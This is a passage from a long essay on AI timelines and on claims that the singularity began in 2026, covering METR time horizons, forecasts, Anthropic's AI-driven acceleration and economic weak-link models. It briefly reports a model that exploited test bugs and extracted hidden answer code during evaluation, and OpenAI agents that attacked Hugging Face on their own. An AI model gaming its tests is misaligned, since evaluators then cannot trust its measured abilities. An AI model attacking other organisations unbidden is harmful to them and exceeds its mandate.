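The question also asks whether panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, and that agreement could come some time after AGI arrives. The panel's first report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, used similar wording and presented predictions about panelists' future opinions as if they were probabilities of the events themselves. The institute corrected this after readers pointed it out.

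### Extending METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a trend that people can extend without asking for anyone's opinion. It gives AI systems a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. For each system, it then fits a curve of success rate against task length. A system's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50 per cent.

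The horizon is the time a *person* would need to do the task. A system might finish or fail a 16-hour task in one hour, and at its 50 per cent horizon it fails half the time. METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 with a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours, but an 80 per cent horizon of only 3 hours and 6 minutes.

For the 50 per cent horizon to grow from 16 hours to a working month, or 167 hours, it must increase 10.4-fold, which takes about 3.4 doublings. If it keeps doubling about every four months, as it has in recent years, it will reach a working month in 14 months, around July 2027. At the average pace since 2019, about seven months per doubling, it will take 24 months, until about May 2028. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations that put the automation of months-long AI research projects in mid-2028.

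The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected much slower progress than the trend implies. Its median expert thought AI would reach an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours by 2030, and its median superforecaster by 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours in under six months. Either the experts expected the trend to end soon, or many of them had not calculated how soon it would reach eight hours.

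There are good reasons not to trust the line too far. The full title of METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

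Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such attempts as successes or failures.

The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that test tasks are much tidier than real work. Data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI imply far shorter horizons than METR's chart, and OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicts. Automating research depends on how well AI does real work, so this is probably the best evidence against a simple extrapolation. However, four months is a short period,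 and staff may hand over harder work as the systems improve, which would hide some of the progress.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, coding is fully automated and AI then reaches superintelligence, all within 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that this timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing. He also said they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, although a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one.

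The group first used METR's horizon to forecast the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they no longer rely on it alone because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and because people disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much judgement this involves. Kokotajlo cut the 80 per cent horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by six months.

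Their preferred alternative uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo estimated the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift for an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If the present uplift is only 1.04, which he considers roughly a lower bound, the date moves to 2030. A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date. The group found this reassuring, although the same people chose the inputs for all three methods.

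The group's medians have moved in both directions. With its model of late 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026 they changed these to mid-2028 and mid-2030. A larger change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, which is roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

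The main cause was a METR report on Anthropic. According to the summary in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November.

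Their methods of extrapolating from there give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. But the new evidence concerns one company, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of what METR considered most useful. METR also thinks the true overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it is 1.3, with the same 80 per cent share, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

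The group also grades its own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75. If progress continued at 65 per cent, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August their range was 70 to 90 per cent. In November they concluded that AI's contribution to the speed of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The earlier grades also cover benchmark scores, revenue and other predictions, so this does not mean that progress is ahead of the scenario overall.

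### Prediction platforms

On Metaculus, a forecasting website, anyone can submit a probability and change it whenever they like. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", based on around 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", based on around 1,900.

The four-year gap comes from the criteria. The easier question requires one system that can pass a short Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game. The harder one requires a system that can pass a two-hour Turing test in which experts try to identify the machine, score highly in exams and programming, and use a robot to assemble a model car. A system could therefore transform AI research without meeting the harder criteria, if robotics lagged.

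In 2020 the median forecast was that general AI would arrive in roughly half a century. The median date moved much earlier in 2022 and 2023, as language models improved, and has since stayed mostly in the early 2030s. Forecasters have the advantage that they can update within hours of a new result, while a survey can take 21 months to appear. But they can also copy each other, so the opinions of 1,900 forecasters are not all independent.

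### Reasons for later dates

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, expects machines to match human intelligence eventually, but not through language models. He argues that text carries too little information about the physical world. He estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old had taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had from text. He would rather train systems to make abstract predictions about what will happen in the world, so that they can plan by predicting the results of their actions.

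LeCun has also argued that models which write one word at a time accumulate errors. If each word has a 0.1 per cent chance of ruining the answer, a 1,000-word answer succeeds 37 per cent of the time and a 10,000-word answer almost never does. This calculation assumes that a model cannot correct its mistakes. Today's systems often can, and they could hardly complete tasks lasting many hours otherwise. His point about the physical world is stronger. It matters a lot for forecasts that cover every task or occupation, but perhaps little for forecasts about AI research, which happens mostly on computers.

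Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI agents could not yet do the job of an employee or intern because they did not keep learning from experience and were poor at using a computer. He had learned from working on self-driving that an impressive demonstration comes long before a reliable product, since going from 90 to 99 per cent reliability takes about as much work as going from 99 to 99.9.

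By METR's figures, requiring Claude Mythos Preview to succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of 50 shortened its time horizon at least fivefold, equivalent to nine months or more of progress at the recent pace. Many jobs require far more than 80 per cent reliability. Karpathy based his estimate of a decade on intuition from about 15 years in the field, and he gave it before the advances of 2026.

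Some people take both early and late dates seriously. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance of AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs at 25 per cent by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He suggests three reasons it might come later: the top of the human range may be harder to reach because there is less training data from it, improvised memory may not replace real learning, and growth in computing power may slow from about 2028.

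Some researchers who think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough still give it an early date. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers in which 52 per cent said such a breakthrough was needed and 66 per cent said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18 per cent must therefore have held both views.

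### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date made | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Autumn 2023 | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Autumn 2023 | 2116 |
| AI Impacts' fourth survey, reported by Portfolio | Every task, as above | December 2024 | 2042 |
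| AI Impacts' fourth survey, reported by Portfolio | Every occupation, as above | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Panelists agree that AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Poll reported by Playtech | AI matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks | October 2026 | In three to five years |
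| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system, including robotics | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Undated | 2034 |
| Karpathy | AGI | October 2025 | About 2035 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland | Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2030 |
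| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher, with no deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | 2027 |

Some of the difference between the dates must come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, because wording can't explain all of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers only non-physical work, yet its experts give a later date than AI Impacts' respondents, whose definition includes physical tasks. The Institute's experts also answered more than a year after AI Impacts' respondents did, following a great deal of progress in AI.

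### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several groups of experts have badly underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. AI achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In spring 2026 the institute's panel expected METR's 80 per cent horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year, but it had already passed three hours by the time the survey closed.

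The forecasts for mathematics look the least accurate. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI at most a 30 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the seven. If the proof stands, the 27-year forecast was too long by more than two decades, though a strict judge might not count a proof with a human co-author.

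Even people who follow AI research closely expected less from 2026. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimates the AI Futures Project uses, had predicted that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

Other forecasts expected progress too early. Good expected his ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 had not come true by then. *AI 2027* has been too fast on most of its measurable predictions. The scenario had China merging its AI projects in mid-2026, but by August its forecasters saw no sign of this. They said their biggest error was predicting that public attention to AI would grow, because the survey they had chosen to track it showed no increase.

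A probability is harder to judge right or wrong. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022. It didn't arrive, but events with a 10 per cent chance should not happen nine times out of ten. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, which is about a year away.

Experts have mostly predicted dates that were too late for problems where a computer or an examiner can check the answer, and too early for changes in gadgets, politics and public opinion. This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and nobody has scored enough forecasts to know how far to trust it. If it holds, it supports early dates for automated AI research but not for the automation of every job, where it is evidence against them.

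## Claims that the singularity has already begun

Some people think the singularity began in 2026. Most of them run or helped found AI companies. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the first five statements in the table. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports Musk's second declaration, and TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports Alexandr Wang's.

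| 2026 | Who | Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Elon Musk | "we have entered the singularity" | Not stated |
| May | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity" | Close, but not there |
| July | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agrees that it has arrived | People can't keep up with how fast AI improves itself |
| August | Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe | The world entered it "as of January 1st" | A sudden change in business |
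| October | Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | "The singularity is here" | AI is starting to speed up all of science |
| November | Elon Musk | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" | Superintelligence exists |
| November | Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer | "Superintelligence is arriving" | AI will soon outperform the best people in nearly every field |

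Musk made his November claim in reply to a joke about the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that an Anthropic researcher had just solved with the company's AI. He did not name the system he meant or give any evidence. Altman made his claim on a podcast. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) notes that he spoke days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own.

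The Collisons admitted in their letter to investors that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", but they did have figures to support their claim. Stripe told Kahn that many of its measures had jumped in January and stayed high. The number of companies formed through its incorporation service more than doubled, and the median business that joined Stripe in 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than the median business from 2025 had at the same stage. The Nasdaq Economic Institute also found 20 per cent more one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. These figures suggest that AI has made it much easier to start a business, especially alone, but they provide little evidence about whether technology in general is advancing faster.

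In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting in Bangkok, Clark made the most careful case that the singularity has already begun. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, borrows Vinge's idea that progress becomes too fast for people to keep up with. He argues that for half a century countries have needed more and more researchers to produce new ideas, and that AI can now do some of this work. As evidence, he mentions solutions to old mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed from scratch with AI, trials of drugs that AI largely designed, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. These examples are impressive, but they don't show how fast science is advancing, which is what Clark's claim is about. He also expects most of the acceleration to happen in "the coming years".

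### The replies

The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes several sceptics from the summer. One of them, Gary Marcus, a scientist who often criticises the AI industry, complained that none of the executives had defined what they meant by the singularity. His complaint was fair then, though Clark has since given a definition. Marcus's test is whether technological growth has escaped human control, and he says it has not, because people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off". He also points to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people. If such a moment ever comes, he doesn't expect it this decade. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and conscious AI as speculative and "made up".

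Marcus and Clark disagree less than it seems, because science could speed up a great deal while people could still switch the machines off.

LeCun replied to Musk that supposed superintelligence still can't drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do with about 20 hours of practice. He added that robots can't match an untrained eight-year-old. This is a good answer to Musk, because superintelligence has to far exceed people in nearly every field, but a weaker one to Clark, because an AI can speed up mathematics without being able to drive.

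Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney object to comparing AI with human intelligence. They say there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. People imagine a mind catching up with theirs because the systems talk like them. Riemer and Peter think this is why the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents sounded like an awakening. They see the attack as a gross failure of OpenAI's security. If they are right, asking whether machines have passed the human level makes little sense, but one can still ask whether AI speeds up research.

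Nick Bostrom takes a middle view. He thinks people might enter the singularity the way someone falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon, without noticing anything but unable ever to return. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. But today's AI can't keep learning on the job, so he compares it to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day". If Bostrom is right, the fact that life still feels normal is neither evidence for the singularity nor evidence against it, so the claims have to be tested by measurement.

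### How much faster Anthropic is working

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic, and the results depend heavily on what is measured. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* cites the company's report that its own models wrote 80 per cent of its new code in May. Clark says its researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in its first four years. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's investigation of the company, including informal polls of staff. Those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But METR found that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

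METR considered the polls very weak evidence. According to Infobae, staff answered with little effort, and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if AI made people 12 times as fast at half of the work and no faster at the rest, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR's own estimate has a stronger basis. Its researchers spent 11 weeks on the investigation, interviewed about 15 employees and saw results for unreleased models. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

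That interval understates the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on these than on others. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

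METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But computing power was still growing, so the finding doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating without new inputs. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop was still too weak for that, though their paper appeared seven weeks before METR's report.

Anthropic's own threshold for this kind of acceleration is roughly that AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how quickly the company's position changed. In an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it wrote that it had met the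 threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

METR suspects the date should be earlier. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

People still run the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that today's AI can't build its successor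 without people but may soon be able to, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI's target date for an AI researcher that can advance the field is March 2028.

### What public models show

The acceleration is much harder to see in models that the public can use. By Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra 13 months later, or about 16 points a year, which is only slightly faster. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi, in *AI #195*, says is level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index.

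Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points, so a steady gain of 14 points a year is equivalent to about three doublings a year. That is very fast exponential growth, but an intelligence explosion requires the yearly gain to keep increasing, and the public scores do not clearly show this.

Zvi explains how both sets of numbers can be right. Based on public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included. Anthropic's estimates have also risen with each new model, from at least 1.5 times the old pace in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. If companies keep their most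 capable systems internal for months before release, public scores will show an acceleration late.

Ramez Naam argued in September that no intelligence explosion was imminent. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises his three reasons. OpenAI's data showed that AI could automate only short pieces of research, diminishing returns would make faster progress exponentially more expensive, and he saw no sign that progress was accelerating. METR's report has weakened the last reason, at least for Anthropic. The other two still hold, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support part of the argument. They find that AI progress has sped up, but each unit costs more than the one before.

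METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data, and found none that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Its researchers said they had little confidence in this conclusion because their understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

### What the mathematics shows

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a different reply to Naam. He thinks AI research is much like the mathematics that AI has recently mastered. In 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. If he is right, AI research could soon advance just as suddenly.

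The Millennium problem was Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. OpenAI announced a solution from an unreleased model in September. In October it released 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors. Mathematicians told Kahn that working through the proofs would take months or even years. The release shows that AI can produce research-level mathematics in huge quantities, but nobody will know how many of the problems it has solved until people have checked the remaining papers.

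The Riemann Hypothesis is on much firmer ground. It is a conjecture from 1859 about a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain the language and its main mathematical library declared "full confidence" in it. They checked four things:

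- the library's statement of the hypothesis is correct
- the code compiles, which dozens of people confirmed
- the code proves exactly that statement and not a slightly different one
- several independent proof checkers accept the proof

Using one program to check another is less circular here than it may seem. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's checker, unlike Claude, is an old-fashioned program that follows fixed rules, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages. For a false proof to pass, all of them would have to miss the same error. The announcement came in the week Anthropic floated on the stock market, which is a reason to be wary of the publicity, but anyone can download the proof and run the checks.

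Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version of the hypothesis, which the communities' statement does not cover. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the original problem, has not decided whether to pay. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president said the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

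The proof does not show that Claude can work without people. By Alpöge's account, he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. People may also have been able to solve the problem without AI. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Mathematicians are still checking Masullo's draft, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If it is correct, he and Claude reached the same result within months of each other.

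Musk treated the proof as the work of superintelligence. Wang concluded that AI will soon automate AI research, which he describes in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) as "much less intellectually demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis". He may be right about the difficulty, but testing a new model design is much slower and more expensive than checking a proof. Understanding AI also raises the possibility that skill at mathematics and coding doesn't carry over to other work, so the same system could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

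### Which meaning fits

The evidence fits Yudkowsky's three meanings of "singularity" to different degrees. It partly fits accelerating change. The modest claim there, that people expect too little change, has held up well for AI. Even METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Mathematics has changed even faster than AI research. But Clark's claim requires a similar acceleration across science or technology as a whole, which nobody has measured.

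The event horizon has not been reached. It requires minds that surpass people in general, and systems that can't learn on the job or drive in all conditions don't qualify. The closest case so far is in mathematics. The Fields medallist James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof, so in one narrow area a machine has already gone further than people can follow. Even there, people chose the problem and knew what a solution would have to prove. They are also starting to catch up. Zvi reports that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines.

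The criterion of an intelligence explosion is partly met if the term covers the feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, but not if it means only the explosion itself. That loop very probably exists at Anthropic. A doubled pace is remarkable, but fitting two years of progress into one is far less than fitting years into a few months. People also still control the process. Anthropic has just postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, which supports Marcus's point that people can stop. If the loop strengthens, Clark will have been right that the singularity began in 2026, but if it fades, 2026 will look like an unusually fast year.

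## Whether faster AI means faster change in society

The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes mostly from one company. Even if that acceleration continues, hospitals, courts and factories may keep changing at their usual pace. There would then be no technological singularity in the sense of change faster than people can follow, however good the models became.

The best-known case for gradual change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades and stayed under human control. They expect AI to keep getting more capable, but argue that its economic effects would be gradual even if researchers could improve AI methods arbitrarily fast.

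### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four things that people often group together as "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require firms, laws and social norms to change.

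They worry least about the speed of invention, though they think it has limits too. AI researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas. They neglected neural networks for decades, and for most of the past decade they have built on a single design, the transformer. More papers may not help, since a study of 241 academic subjects found that new ideas struggle more to break through in fields that publish more.

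Innovation is slow when a product has to learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took over two decades, because a car that learns from its mistakes can kill someone. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gives two reasons for this delay: developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn the same job separately in each organisation.

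Adoption takes time because people have to change their habits. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures are now old, but there is still a gap between how many people use AI and how much they use it, which headline user numbers don't show.

Electricity is the main example of slow diffusion. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had hardly affected the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by installing electric motors in buildings designed for steam. The gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around the production line, which also required new buildings, new training and more autonomy for workers.

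AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating who will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. A newer tool, which the health software company Epic sold to hospitals to detect sepsis, shows why caution makes sense. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that comes too late to warn the doctor.

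The comparison with electricity has a weakness, because a factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and wiring, while most office workers can open a new AI model on the computer they already have. In a September 2025 reply to critics in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that making a model available (deployment) is different from people taking it up (diffusion). ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but had apparently added only another 100 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users tried one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

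That reply also corrects the common misunderstanding that a weak AI model supports the essay's theory. Many readers became more sympathetic to the essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. The newsletter calls this strange, because the theory is about slow institutions and doesn't depend on how capable any one model is. This position is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to test.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position on recursive self-improvement is easier to challenge. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, had been surprised that their essay barely mentioned it. They answered that an AI cannot overcome bottlenecks in the outside world by improving its own design, and that AI researchers were in any case "nowhere close" to self-improvement. The second claim looks much weaker given METR's finding that AI has helped roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic. Narayanan and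 Kapoor had admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong about everything if self-improvement was achieved.

### Weak links

Economists make the argument more exact by extending the limit on partly automated AI research to the whole economy. Suppose a firm takes 100 days to launch a product and spends 90 of them on design, programming and paperwork. Even if AI makes those steps instant, the other steps still take 10 days, so AI can speed up the launch at most tenfold.

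Charles Jones, whose 1995 growth model economists now apply to AI research, calls the steps that stay slow "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe an economy in which output Y depends on the output Yi of many tasks:

Y = (Σ Yi^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is set below 1, so every task is essential. If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1/(Σ 1/Yi). The same formula describes the product launch, where Yi is the speed of a step, 1/Yi is the time it takes, and the times add up. If nine of ten equal steps become infinitely fast, Y rises tenfold.

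The limit is very sensitive to σ. With the same nine steps automated, output rises about threefold if σ is one third, a hundredfold if σ is two thirds, and 10,000-fold if σ is 0.8. "Ten times at most" is correct for steps that follow one another at a fixed speed, but an economy can rearrange itself, for example by moving people from automated paperwork to the slow steps. Jones and Tonetti cite a recent estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for how well machines replace labour, a related but different quantity.

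Jones and Tonetti also use the model to explain the past. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same kind of task. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the model implies that they would have lost 87 per cent of the productivity growth they achieved by 2023. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to measure which tasks firms had automated. They call this measurement "heroic", which is a reason to treat the results with caution.

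They simulate two cases for the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth keeps accelerating and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. In both cases, automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation, but growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

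These dates are not very stable, because the paper is a draft and comes with a warning that its numbers may change. A few weeks before the March draft, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quoted an earlier version as predicting output 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey thinks economists expect so much less than AI researchers do mainly because they believe in weak links.

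One can accept the model and still expect much faster change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040 and predicts at least 30 per cent instead, mainly on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. An economy growing at 13 per cent a year doubles in under six years, and one growing at 30 per cent doubles in under three.

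Weak links also offer no protection against harm. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can do great harm. Someone who uses AI to break into the financial system needs only one way in. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, agree that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. They think society should respond by becoming more resilient, but their argument for slow economic change is not a reason to expect misuse to be slow.

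### Nordhaus's tests

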